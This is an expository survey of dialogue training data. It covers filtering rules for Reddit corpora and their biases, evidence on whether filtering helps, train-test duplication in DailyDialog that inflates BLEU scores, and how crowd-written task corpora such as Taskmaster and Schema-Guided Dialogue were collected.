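The first of these rules removes a record if the response has "word repetitions of at least three words", which presumably catches replies such as "no no no no". Some researchers repair such text instead. Zhou and colleagues keep one copy of any phrase that repeats more than six times in a sentence. Mi and colleagues shorten a run of one repeated character to three, which preserves written laughter in Chinese.

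Another rule crudely tests for English by requiring a response to contain at least one of the 50 most frequent English words, such as "the", "of" or "a". The test takes little compute and removes plenty of foreign text, but it also rejects English replies such as "Thanks!" and "Congratulations!" and accepts some foreign ones. The Spanish "Voy a casa" ("I'm going home") passes because "a" is a word in both languages.

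Zhang and colleagues also remove responses that contain square brackets, because brackets may be markup. Reddit's link syntax puts the link text in square brackets, so the rule backs up the URL filter. It also removes responses with ordinary remarks in brackets, such as a note that the writer has edited the comment.

Some filters catch offensive language by matching each response against a large blocklist of phrases. Such a list misses insults made of ordinary words. In a safety test, Roller and colleagues found that a word list flagged 4.4% of their small model's replies to Reddit contexts, while a classifier flagged 17.8%. They also warn that clean training data isn't enough to prevent offensive replies, because models tend to copy their context and an offensive user can still draw one out.

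The most unusual rule targets bland responses. Zhang and colleagues break each response into trigrams, or runs of three consecutive words, and remove the record if at least 90% of the trigrams have appeared more than 1,000 times. The six trigrams in "I don't know what you mean by that" are probably all common, so the rule would remove it. "I don't know what derailleur you mean" (a derailleur is a bicycle's gear-changing mechanism) has five trigrams, three of which contain the rare word, so at most 40% are common and the response stays.

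The rule removes a reply when at least 90% of its trigrams are common. One rare word in the middle of a reply makes three trigrams rare, which is enough to keep a reply of up to 31 words (29 trigrams) but not one of 32 words, where 27 of 30 trigrams can still be common. Few long replies consist almost entirely of common trigrams, so the rule mostly removes short stock phrases. Zhang and colleagues say that such replies make up about 1% of the data. The rule addresses a weakness of response training, which favours the most likely reply. Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule for EVA.

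Some rules in other lists also remove ordinary English. Roller and colleagues delete comments shorter than five characters, such as "Yes.", along with all the replies below them. They also delete comments that begin with a character outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. This removes much foreign text, but also English comments that open with an emoji or a curly quotation mark, which many phones insert automatically. *PLATO-2* removes messages with strings such as "r/" and "u/", which mark the names of subreddits and users. If the filter matches these strings anywhere in the text, it also removes messages containing "either/or" or "you/your".

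### Whose text the filters remove

A blocklist matches words regardless of who uses them or why, so it affects some groups much more than others. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included dialect in their manual word list for EVA, along with obscene and sensitive words, names, unknown abbreviations and terms such as the names of rare viruses. One listed word removes the whole dialogue, so a speaker of a regional dialect who asks about an uncommon illness is unlikely to appear in the corpus.

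In English, the best evidence comes from web text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) compared C4, a large collection of web pages, with and without a blocklist. The blocklist lowered the frequency of every grammatical feature of African American Language that the study could detect. The most common feature in the unfiltered version, leaving out "is" or "are" as in "he running", became far rarer. The study also ran 16 automated filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on text that a classifier linked to African American or White speakers. Thirteen were more likely to remove the text linked to African American speakers.

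Eleven of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of African American speakers than to song lyrics and social-media posts. This is encouraging for transcribed conversation, but Reddit comments are closer to the social-media posts. The C4 blocklist removed many texts that annotators judged offensive or stereotyped, but it missed many others, some because the writers had respelled a banned word or replaced letters with asterisks.

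Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied topics instead of dialect. Among web sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, they measured the share that each filter flagged. A list of sexual vocabulary used to clean C4 flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people, 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people and 99.3% of those that mention Central Americans. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender ones (5.7%), because it contains no words aimed at transgender people. The bias therefore depends on which words are on the list. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these percentages overstate how often a filter would remove an ordinary sentence on the same subject.

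Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is probably too high for flagged text in general. It still suggests that the filters remove a lot of harmless text.

In a dialogue corpus, one listed word in the middle of an advice thread can cause a blocklist filter to wrongly remove the question above it, the answers below it or both, depending on the unit of text the filter removes.

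URL rules disproportionately remove sourced claims, because Reddit users usually support a claim by linking to the evidence. "The patent dates from 1888" passes every set of rules in the table, but the same sentence with a link to the patent fails most of them. The filtered data therefore contains many people stating facts and very few giving a source. The effect is strongest in forums that require sources, where the best-supported answers are the most likely to be removed. None of the dialogue studies in the table measured how many sourced answers their URL rules removed. Zhu and colleagues had the most reason to measure this, because they wanted a model that would use the facts supplied to it.

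### What filtering does to the trained model

An ablation, which here means training the same model with and without a filter and comparing the results, would settle whether these rules do more good than harm. The studies in the table above report no such test of their limits. Zhu and colleagues analysed their two pre-training tasks, the share of words they chose as keywords, and the model that chose them, but not the URL rule or the 256-token limit. Zhang and colleagues did not test the 200-word limit.

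Roller and colleagues unintentionally came closest to testing the filter's effect when they trained their smallest model on a less filtered version of the Reddit data. That model also differs from the others in size and vocabulary, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

The limits seem to have spread by imitation. The 128-token limit appears in Meena's list, then in BlenderBot's and *PLATO-2*'s. It suits BlenderBot, which reads at most 128 tokens of context, but that reason concerns the model, not conversation. *ChatPLUG* (2023), which describes a later Chinese chatbot, introduces its rules for URL strings and other noise with the words "Following previous work". By contrast, *Flipping the Dialogue* explains its 25-word limit on simulated user turns. The researchers saw that longer turns tended to give away the whole problem at once. They chose that number by inspection too, and they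 applied it to a model's output rather than training data.

The closest thing to an ablation in dialogue is *EVA2.0* (Gu, Wen and colleagues, 2022). Gu and colleagues cleaned the corpus behind EVA and added some other sources, ending with 0.4 billion dialogues, down from 1.4 billion. A model with 300 million parameters trained on this data did about as well as the original EVA, which has 2.8 billion. On single-turn contexts, its replies shared more words with the human ones, scoring 16.2 against EVA's 13.1. Gu and colleagues credit careful data cleaning, and Mi and colleagues cite the result as evidence that strict filtering matters more than volume.

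The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because Gu and colleagues also changed the model's architecture and how it picks words. In their own tests, changing only how the large model picks words moved its score on the same contexts from 12.2 to 17.0, a bigger difference than the one they attribute to the data. They report that cleaning raised the corpus's relevance score from 55.2 to 93.8, but relevance was one of the scores they filtered on, so it was bound to rise.

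Even if the whole gain came from the data, it would be little evidence about the effect of removing URLs, because most of the weight in Gu and colleagues' quality score went to a classifier that judges whether a response fits its context. *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (2020) supports that kind of filter. Consecutive lines in film subtitles are often unrelated because the scene has changed. The study scored how well each pair of lines fits together and found that removing poor pairs improved the models' responses in more than one language and at more than one corpus size.

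However, removing too much of a small corpus can make results worse. *Stop Filtering* (2022) used several scoring methods to keep either 80% or 50% of DailyDialog and of a subtitle corpus. Keeping 80% helped slightly on the subtitles and hurt somewhat on DailyDialog, which is far smaller. Keeping 50% hurt results on both, markedly so on DailyDialog. Consistent with this evidence, Zhu and colleagues apply their filters only to Reddit and WikiDialog, by far their two largest sources.

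The best recent ablations use web pages. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of 670 million tokens of raw web text. Three of the filters resemble DialoGPT's rules: one removes overly repetitive documents (leaving 45% of the text), one requires at least two common words such as "the" or "of" (50%), and one keeps only English (28%). The researchers then trained models of many sizes on each version, for many passes, and measured the loss on separate test text.

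Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text once they had trained for long enough. The researchers also added documents with their words in random order, and models of this larger size eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Large models can apparently distinguish junk from normal text, and they learn something even from the junk.

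Filtering probably still helped DialoGPT, whose models had between 117 million and 762 million parameters and made at most five passes over the data. In the test with shuffled words, the 330-million-parameter model did better without filtering only after about 11 billion tokens of training, or some 16 passes over the original text. Mohri and colleagues also measured how well their models predict educational and general web text, and a model can do that very well and still invent links when asked for a source.

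Rules that sound alike can do different things, so each needs its own test. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, also has a "URL filter", but it removes pages whose own addresses contain banned words and ignores links in the text. It removed about 1% of the pool, while the length filters removed about 40%. When the researchers individually tested a set of text rules borrowed from elsewhere, only two improved the data, one that catches sentences with too many capitalised words and one that catches certain unwanted text patterns.

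*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested blocklists by filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training text. Using a blocklist alone lowered the average score on general-knowledge tests by less than one percentage point. The study also tried sending documents with two or more blocked terms to a trained classifier, which decided whether to remove them. Combined with the same check on a later stage of training data, this slightly improved general knowledge, though it removed less of the hazardous knowledge. A classifier could check dialogues that mention a listed word in the same way. The small drop in average test scores doesn't show that blocklists are harmless, because those scores wouldn't reveal whether a dialect had disappeared from the data.

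Whether a filter removes whole documents or individual tokens also affects the trained model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared the two methods for suppressing medical knowledge. For the same amount of medical knowledge suppressed, removing tokens did less damage to the model's other capabilities at every training scale tested.

A dialogue corpus could use the same idea for links. Extending DialoGPT's turn weights to single tokens would let a researcher give zero weight to only the address. Turn 3 of the bicycle thread would stay in the model's input, and the model would still learn from turn 4, but it would not be trained to write addresses. The linked page would still be missing from the input, so turn 3 would remain an answer without its main content.

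## DailyDialog and the dialogues found in both training and test data

DailyDialog has little need for URL and length filters because its text comes from English lessons. Its main flaw is that many dialogues appear more than once, often with one copy in the training data and another in the test data.

### Conversations written for learners

Li and colleagues don't name the websites they crawled for the dialogues. They removed duplicates from the raw text, dropped dialogues with more than two speakers and ran an automatic spelling corrector. This left 13,118 dialogues, averaging 7.9 turns and 114.7 tokens. They randomly split these into 11,118 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

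Three people with a background in communication theory labelled every turn for intention and emotion, and their labels agreed 78.9% of the time. The four intentions are giving information (45.2% of turns), asking questions (28.6%), making requests or suggestions (16.8%), and a fourth that is mostly accepting or refusing a request or making an offer (9.4%). The emotion labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and "other", which covers 83.1% of turns. Li and colleagues also sorted the dialogues into ten topics, the largest being relationships (33%), ordinary life (28%) and work (14%). Training a model only to produce responses does not use these labels, but many researchers use the corpus to train programs that recognise emotions.

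The main copy of the corpus on the dataset and model hosting site Hugging Face, *daily_dialog*, has a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, according to its page. This lets people copy and adapt the corpus for non-commercial purposes if they give credit and share any adaptation on the same terms. Li and colleagues don't name the websites, so users can't check whether the people who wrote the lessons agreed to these terms.

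Li and colleagues think the dialogues reflect how people talk in daily life. But lesson writers have to imagine what people would say, and Ryan and Granville (2020) point to striking differences between language textbook writers' intuitions and real talk. *Dialogue Coherence Assessment Without Explicit Dialogue Act Labels* (2019) compares DailyDialog with Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls. A Switchboard call has on average 192 utterances of about 9 words each, while a DailyDialog dialogue has 8 of about 15 words. Switchboard also contains interruptions and noises such as "uh-oh", which are absent from DailyDialog.

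DailyDialog's conversations are much shorter than those in Candor, a collection of video calls between strangers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) got just over 2,000 turns by one of the two speakers from eight Candor conversations, or about 250 per conversation, while a speaker in DailyDialog has about four. DailyDialog is also less emotional than a corpus of scenes from the television comedy *Friends*. In *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), 83.2% of DailyDialog's turns have a neutral label, against 47.0% in the *Friends* corpus.

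Some lesson dialogues also seem to be written to practise a grammar point. *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (2025), which uses DailyDialog and a similar collection, gives a sample in which one speaker complains "you should have told me" and later "you might have told me before".

DailyDialog's tidy turns are good targets for training a chatbot to write clear, polite English. But the contexts are just as tidy, so the model trains on few replies to half-finished sentences or sudden changes of subject. The same limitation affects *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), which used 4,000 DailyDialog turns as scripts for synthetic speech to simulate realistic conversation.

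### Measuring the overlap

A test set is meant to measure how a model handles dialogues it has not seen. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, found that 23.15% of DailyDialog's test samples are identical to training samples. A sample here is one turn of context and its response, so about 1,560 of the 6,740 test samples are copies. They think the websites DailyDialog was crawled from shared teaching materials, so the crawler collected the same dialogue from more than one site.

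To find near-copies as well, they treat each text as a collection of words, ignoring word order, and compute an overlap ratio between two texts u and v:

R(u, v) = 2|u ∩ v| / (|u| + |v|)

Here |u| and |v| are the numbers of words in the two texts, and |u ∩ v| is the number they share. The ratio is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they have all the same words. For two samples x = (c, r) and x′ = (c′, r′), each made up of a context and a response, the overlap ratio is the smaller of two ratios:

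R(x, x′) = min{R(c, c′), R(r, r′)}

Taking the minimum of the context and response ratios prevents stock phrases from counting as copies. Suppose two unrelated dialogues contain the question "How are you?" One person answers "Fine, thanks" and the other answers "My knee hurts". The contexts have a ratio of 1, but the responses have a ratio of 0, so the minimum is 0. The average would be 0.5, which would make the samples look half-copied. A test sample's overlap ratio is the highest of these minimums across all training samples.

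One of the paper's examples has the training context "Nice to meet you, Mr. Wilson" and the response "Tim, please. Please be seated." The test set has the same exchange, but with "B ::" before the context and "A ::" before the response to mark the speakers. Wen, Luo and Mou give an overlap ratio of 0.80. Ignoring case and ordinary punctuation, counting each different word once, and treating the double colon as a word produces the same figure. The training response has four words (tim, please, be, seated), and the test response has the same four plus "a" and "::", so the ratio is 2 × 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.80. The contexts have six and eight words and share six, which gives 0.86, so the lower of the two ratios is 0.80.

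Another example shows why the cut-off has to be fairly high. "Do you have a fever?" and "Do you have an airsickness?" get similar answers beginning "I don't know", and the two samples have a ratio of 0.60 even though they are different exchanges. For their experiments, the researchers removed test samples with a ratio above 0.80, so the Wilson exchange, at exactly 0.80, would stay in the test set.

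It is odd that so many copies remain, since Li and colleagues removed duplicates and state that the test responses do not occur in the training set. They don't describe how they looked for duplicates. They ran the spelling corrector after removing duplicates, so two copies that differed by a typing error could have become identical. That can't explain the Wilson exchange, where the copies still differ.

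### How copies inflate test scores

Researchers often score a model's responses with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the model's output with a reference, here the response in the corpus. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU-N combines these for lengths 1 to N:

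BLEU-N = BP × exp((1/N) Σₙ log pₙ)

The exponential term is the geometric mean of the precisions. BP penalizes short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference is "Bring it in tomorrow morning" and the model writes "Bring it back tomorrow morning", four of the five words match, and so do two of the four word pairs, "bring it" and "tomorrow morning". BLEU-2 is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, or about 63 out of 100. "Leave it with us today" would be an equally good reply from a bicycle shop, but it shares no word pair with the reference and scores 0. BLEU scores in open-ended conversation are therefore low for models that haven't memorised the reference, and a model that has memorised it scores far higher.

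Wen, Luo and Mou fine-tuned Google's T5-small language model on DailyDialog. Its BLEU-2 score was about 34 on the original test set and about 8 after they removed the overlapping samples. If every copy scored 100 and the rest scored 8, copies would have to make up about 28% of the test set to produce a score of 34. BLEU doesn't average samples this simply, but the estimate is consistent with the 23.15% of samples that are identical, plus some near-copies.

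The model also appeared to guess the other speaker's name. Given only "Nice to see you, Patrick", it replied, "Bob! I hear your team won the match." Nothing in the context gives the name Bob or mentions a team. The reply was in the training data, and it earned a perfect score because the test set contains the same exchange.

Training time then distorts the results, because a model that goes over the data more often memorises more of it. Wen, Luo and Mou found the same problem in OpenSubtitles, a corpus of film dialogue, where 34.49% of test samples were identical to training samples. The model's score on the original test set was still rising after 1,000 passes over the data. Two published studies had reported BLEU-2 scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on this corpus, and Wen, Luo and Mou argue that such figures depend largely on when training stopped.

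The 2017 results for DailyDialog already showed signs that some dialogues were in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues tested systems that look up a stored response and models that generate their own. The best look-up system scored 25.8 on BLEU-2 and 19.4 on BLEU-4, while no generative model scored above 0.9 on BLEU-4. A stored response that only resembles the reference will rarely share runs of four words with it, so the look-up system probably scored so well on BLEU-4 because it often found an exact copy.

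Wen, Luo and Mou also retrained several models on a cleaned version of the corpus. Two of them, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, came from recent papers that had reported improvements over earlier models on overlapping data.

| Model | BLEU-2 with one turn of context | BLEU-2 with several turns |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 6.56 | 7.06 |
| Transformer, trained from scratch | 7.33 | 7.35 |
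| GPT-2, pre-trained | 7.67 | 8.55 |
| T5-small, pre-trained | 8.74 | 9.49 |
| AdaLabel | 6.72 | 6.13 |
| DialogBERT | 5.42 | 6.34 |

Neither DialogBERT nor AdaLabel, the two newer models, beat even the Transformer trained from scratch. The comparison is a little unfair to DialogBERT, which chose its words partly at random, as in its original paper, while the other models always chose the most likely word. Random choice tends to lower BLEU. AdaLabel did not have this disadvantage, although it did beat the plain Transformer on the cleaned film dialogue. The ranking of published models had depended partly on how well they memorised the training data.

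### Removing the copies

Wen, Luo and Mou repaired the corpus in several steps:

1. They compared whole dialogues instead of single samples. They computed R(u, v) for the full text of each pair of dialogues, without the minimum, and gave each dialogue its highest ratio with any other dialogue in the corpus.
2. If a dialogue's ratio was above a threshold, they removed it and kept the dialogue it overlapped with most.
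3. Some dialogues have more than one copy, so they recomputed the ratios and repeated the removal until there was nothing left to remove.
4. They divided the remaining dialogues into new training, validation and test sets. Deleting copies only from the old validation and test sets would have left those sets small and the scores unreliable.
5. They split the dialogues into context-response pairs and removed exact repeats. This last step caught exchanges such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome", which occur in unrelated dialogues.

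With one turn of context, the number of training pairs fell from 76,052 to 60,005, and the total for all three sets fell by 18%, from 89,861 to 73,554. Very few of the removed pairs were stock conversational exchanges, so most of the loss came from repeated dialogues.

The method can miss a dialogue that is part of a longer one. If a short dialogue has 60 different words and a longer one contains all of it plus 60 new words, the ratio is 2 × 60 / (60 + 120), or 0.67. A containment test avoids this by measuring the share of the shorter text that occurs in the longer one. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) uses one to check evaluation prompts against training data. It first uses hashing, which turns each text into a short code, to find likely matches quickly. A program can compare all 86 million possible pairs of dialogues in DailyDialog, but comparing every pair would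 take far too long for a corpus of millions of dialogues.

Other researchers kept the original training set and removed copies only from the validation and test sets. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, count two dialogues as duplicates if they have the same number of turns and all or at least three of those turns are identical, ignoring case. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, count dialogues as duplicates only if their whole text is identical.

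| Study | What counts as a copy of training data | Copies in the test set | Copies in the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Luo and Mou | an identical context-response pair | 23.15% of pairs | not reported |
| Cai and colleagues | the same number of turns, with at least three identical | 228 of 1,000 dialogues | 177 of 1,000 dialogues |
| Wen, Zhang and Tan | identical full text | 134 of 1,000 dialogues | 101 of 1,000 dialogues |

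The strictest definition finds the fewest copies, because changing one word makes a dialogue count as new. About 94 test dialogues that Cai and colleagues would remove are therefore still in the version that Wen, Zhang and Tan describe as duplicate-free. They test whether models can predict a change of emotion in the next turn, and the models beat a simple baseline by much more on DailyDialog than on three other text corpora. Some of that lead may come from the remaining near-copies, though DailyDialog is also by far the largest of the four.

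Even after copied dialogues are removed, DailyDialog's training and test data share stock phrases, so a system can do well on the test partly by memorizing. Cai and colleagues tried to expand abbreviations such as "n,imfsu" into sentences ("No, I'm fine standing up") to help people with severe motor impairments type faster. On their corrected DailyDialog, a simple lookup table of training sentences did better than a language model with 64 billion parameters that had seen four examples of the task. The language model did better on conversations from a corpus that had not supplied any sentences to the table.

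### Consequences for pre-training

Pre-training counts a dialogue once for each copy, as it does a repeated comment in the Reddit paths, but here the number of copies depends on how many websites used the same lesson. Most of the copies are probably inside the training set, because the 18% drop in the number of pairs corresponds to roughly 2,400 dialogues, while Cai and colleagues found only 405 validation and test dialogues with a copy in the training set.

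Zhu and colleagues list 11,000 dialogues and 76,000 samples for DailyDialog, which matches the uncleaned training set. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for DailyDialog*, for a version prepared by Qi Zhu, the first author of KPT, lists 11,118 dialogues and 87,170 turns in the training set. Leaving out the first turn of each dialogue gives 87,170 − 11,118 = 76,052 pairs, the figure Wen, Luo and Mou report before cleaning. The card also mentions duplicate dialogues whose copies have different topic labels. In this version, each of these has the most common label.

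KPT makes two training examples from every context-response pair, so a pair that appears twice supplies four. The duplicates probably have little effect on the model, because DailyDialog makes up less than 1% of KPT's samples. They don't inflate KPT's published scores either, because Zhu and colleagues tested it on four other corpora.

Testing KPT on DailyDialog, however, will give a misleading score. The cleaned version would be even worse for this than the original, because Wen, Luo and Mou mixed all the dialogues before making their new split. If the split was random, about 85% of the new test dialogues were in the old training set, which KPT was trained on. A safer test set is the original one without its copies, such as the 772 dialogues that Cai and colleagues kept. Even these may overlap with a model's general pre-training data, because DailyDialog came from public websites and a large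 web crawl may include the same lessons.

Newer chat logs also contain repetition. *Flipping the Dialogue* found near-duplicate conversations in WildChat that came from people submitting the same prompt template many times with small changes. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. The researchers counted seven-word sequences in the first user turns and examined the most frequent ones by hand. Removing the near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. They also put all of each user's conversations in either the training set or the test set, and found that only 4.19% of the seven-word sequences in the first user turns overlapped between the two.

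### Which version researchers use now

Some researchers soon adopted the cleaned corpus. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022), for example, uses about 60,000 training pairs from it. But the original is still the default version. TensorFlow's *daily dialog* page loads the Hugging Face copy and lists 11,118 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test dialogues, the same sizes as in 2017.

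Recent papers mostly use the original too. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) gives the 2017 split. The 2026 study that compares DailyDialog with *Friends* trains emotion recognisers on the public split, so their training data may include labelled copies of test turns. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) builds new training, validation and test sets from all 13,118 dialogues. A new split doesn't help unless the researchers also remove the copies or keep matching dialogues in the same set, because random division scatters them again.

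*Socio-Emotional Response Generation* (2024) reports that the researchers were told about the duplicates in the Hugging Face version after they had finished their human evaluation. They retrained their models on the split from the original 2017 paper, which they believed to be free of duplicates, and got similar results. But Wen, Luo and Mou found the overlap in the file from Li's own website, so the new results probably have the same flaw.

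## Taskmaster, MetaLWOZ and Schema-Guided Dialogue: conversations written to order

Google and Microsoft paid people to talk or write about bookings, orders and repairs they didn't need, to create conversations for machines to learn from. Byrne and colleagues argue that a model trained instead on logs of an existing automated system will probably copy that system's limitations. They also argue that recordings of two people talking contain habits of turn-taking and kinds of misunderstanding that may not suit a conversation with a machine.

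The companies used three procedures, which differ in how many people write a conversation and in who decides what happens in it.

### Two people, one of whom plays the machine

John Kelley introduced the Wizard of Oz method in 1984 to help design programs that people could talk to. According to Byrne and colleagues, users who believe a computer is answering soon notice that it understands ordinary sentences and stop simplifying what they say. The synthetic voice and slow pace still keep the conversation simpler than one between two people who know they are talking to each other.

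Byrne and colleagues collected 5,507 spoken dialogues for Taskmaster-1 in this way:

1. A crowd worker read a short instruction, such as to book tickets for a film now showing, in a city other than their own, for themselves and a friend.
2. A trained operator received a list of details to settle, including the cinema, the time and the number of tickets.
3. The worker spoke into a laptop microphone. The operator typed, and a speech synthesiser read each reply aloud.
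4. The operator marked the session as successful or problematic.
5. Other workers transcribed the user's speech and merged it with the typed replies. Google then had the text checked for errors and labelled.

In a sample dialogue, the user asks about "the Regal Neshaminy... No, AMC Neshaminy", and the operator replies, "Could you spell that?" The user spells out the name. A writer working alone would have little reason to include the slip or the request.

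The method is expensive. Operators had two hours of training and weekly meetings, and a worker earned $1.00 to $1.30 for a session of five to seven minutes. To get more variety, Byrne and colleagues sometimes told users to change their minds halfway through the conversation, or told operators to say an item was unavailable. They admit that some users may have guessed a person was answering.

Taskmaster-2 consists entirely of spoken Wizard of Oz dialogues, in which trained call-centre operators played the assistant. Hugging Face lists 17,289 of them in seven domains: restaurants, food ordering, films, hotels, flights, music and sports. Many of the users want to search for something or get a recommendation, whereas almost all users in Taskmaster-1 want to complete a transaction.

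Microsoft built MetaLWOZ by pairing crowd workers with each other, giving each pair a domain and a task, and telling them to converse for ten turns, according to its project page, *MetaLWOz* (2019). Its download page, *MetaLWOz* (2024), gives ten turns as the minimum length. The corpus contains 37,884 dialogues covering 227 tasks in 47 domains, such as bus timetables, flat-hunting, alarms and banking. Microsoft intended the user turns as training targets, as in the competition task that used the corpus.

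A sample of the corpus on Hugging Face shows what pairs of untrained workers produce. Every dialogue in it comes from one deliberately odd domain, the "agreement bot". Judging by the conversations, the worker playing the bot had to agree with everything the user said, but in one task also had to point out that nobody can own property on the Moon. One user writes, "i own rental properties on the moon", and the bot replies, "i doubt you own a property in the moon". The user admits to joking, then claims to be a billionaire who programmed the bot.

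Most dialogues in the sample have exactly 11 turns: the bot's fixed greeting and the ten that Microsoft asked for. Several stop there without a conclusion. One ends with "you still there?" and another with two turns of "hello". In a third, the user complains that the bot is supposed to agree, and the worker answers "honk". The other 46 domains are more sensible than this one, so we can't tell from the sample how common such endings are, but every pair in the corpus had the same reason to stop after ten turns.

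### One worker who writes both sides

The other 7,708 dialogues in Taskmaster-1 are self-dialogues, in which one person writes both speakers' turns. They cover the same six tasks as the spoken ones: ordering pizza, ordering coffee, booking a car repair, arranging a ride, buying film tickets and reserving a restaurant table.

For film tickets, a worker first chose a film and looked up real cinemas, showtimes and prices on the web. The worker then imagined phoning a personal assistant and wrote the whole conversation, with at least ten turns for each speaker. Workers were instructed not to repeat earlier dialogues.

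For one sample, Byrne and colleagues asked for a conversation that fails because of ticket availability. The user wants to see *Shazam!* at four or six o'clock, and the assistant replies that "the 4:10 and the 6:10 pm showings are sold out". The user tries another film, finds that the 7:10 showing has sold out too, and gives up. A single worker invented both the user's request and the sold-out showings.

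Self-dialogues need no microphones, operators or transcribers. Byrne and colleagues collected thousands of them within days, and each cost about a sixth as much as a spoken dialogue.

*TicketTalk* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2020) used the method to collect 23,789 more dialogues, all about film tickets, which Google released as Taskmaster-3. The researchers wrote more than three dozen sets of instructions. The loosest asked only for a conversation in which someone buys tickets from a booking agent. Stricter sets asked for a particular event, such as an error or a change of plan, and often supplied the names and times to use. Others gave the worker a half-finished conversation to complete, so that the researchers could add examples of whatever their model handled badly. The dialogues average about 20 turns.

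### A program that plans and a worker who rewrites

*Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google made Schema-Guided Dialogue to provide conversations that involve many services. A service is something a program can call to search or book, such as a ticket seller's booking system. Each service has a schema that lists its intents (the actions it supports) and slots (the pieces of information those actions use). An intent has required slots, which the system must fill before it can act, and optional slots with default values.

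An invented bicycle-repair service might have two intents, finding a shop and booking a repair. Finding a shop requires the slot "town", and booking requires "shop" and "day". An optional slot, "wheel", might default to "both".

Rastogi and colleagues built working imitations of 45 services and filled them mostly with real names from Freebase, a public database of facts. They then produced each dialogue as follows:

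1. The program gives a simulated user a scenario, a list of up to five intents to carry out in order. The training data uses more than 200 scenarios.
2. The simulated user and a simulated system take turns. At each turn the program chooses one or more moves for the speaker, such as requesting or giving the value of a slot, or offering a result.
3. The choice is partly random, so the same scenario leads to different conversations. The system can query a service only when it has every required slot, which prevents impossible bookings.
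4. When the user has finished with one intent, the program moves to the next in the scenario, or the system suggests a related one, such as reserving a table after a search for restaurants.
5. The program replaces some names with variants ("LA" for "Los Angeles") and turns each move into a stock sentence.
6. One crowd worker rewrites the whole dialogue in natural language but has to repeat the slot values exactly. A program can then find each value in the text by searching for it.

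For the bicycle service, part of the process could look like this:

| Speaker | The program's move | Stock sentence | The worker's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | give town = Leeds | I want a repair shop in Leeds. | My bike's had it. Is there anywhere in Leeds that could fix it? |
| System | offer shop = Hill Cycles | Hill Cycles is a nice repair shop. | You could try Hill Cycles. |
| User | accept; start booking | I like that. I want to book a repair. | Sounds good, can you book me in? |
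| System | request day | Which day do you want? | Sure, what day suits you? |

The worker chooses the words but not what happens in the dialogue. The system asks for the day because the booking can't go ahead without it. One dialogue in the corpus begins, "I wanna change my hair style, help me find a salon", and the system asks where.

The Schema-Guided Dialogue training set has 16,142 dialogues with an average of about 20 turns. Single-domain dialogues average 15 turns, and multi-domain dialogues average 23.

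| Corpus | Who produced the words | Dialogues | Domains | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaLWOZ | two crowd workers | 37,884 | 47 | domain and task |
| Taskmaster-1, spoken | a crowd worker and a trained operator | 5,507 | 6 | details needed for the transaction |
| Taskmaster-1, written | one crowd worker | 7,708 | 6 | details needed for the transaction |
| Taskmaster-2 | a crowd worker and a call-centre operator | 17,289 | 7 | details of the request |
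| Taskmaster-3 | one crowd worker | 23,789 | 1 | details, and calls to a booking service with their results |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue, training set | one crowd worker rewriting a program's outline | 16,142 | 16 | the user's intent and slot values, and the system's moves |

### Conversations without misunderstanding

In a self-dialogue, one person writes both sides of the conversation and so always knows what the other speaker means. Byrne and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids the frustrating confusions that sometimes arise between two people. They also say that workers are good at inventing errors and corrections when asked. But they concede that self-dialogues lack the hesitations and more complicated errors of the spoken dialogues, which a model needs in its training data if it is to handle them.

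Byrne and colleagues trained the same type of model on about 5,000 dialogues of each type. Its perplexity was 16.28 on self-dialogues and 6.44 on spoken ones, and they take the fact that self-dialogues were harder to predict as a sign of greater variety. The self-dialogues also contained more distinct words (17,275 against 13,490). The lower perplexity of the spoken dialogues may have another cause, however. Half the turns in them come from trained operators who worked through the same lists of details for hours, and their replies are probably repetitive. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the users spoke in more or less varied ways.

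Training one model on both types together improved perplexity slightly on spoken dialogues, to 6.04, but lowered BLEU from 15.16 to 13.09. On self-dialogues, perplexity hardly changed and BLEU rose from 4.73 to 5.80. Neither type seems to be a good substitute for the other.

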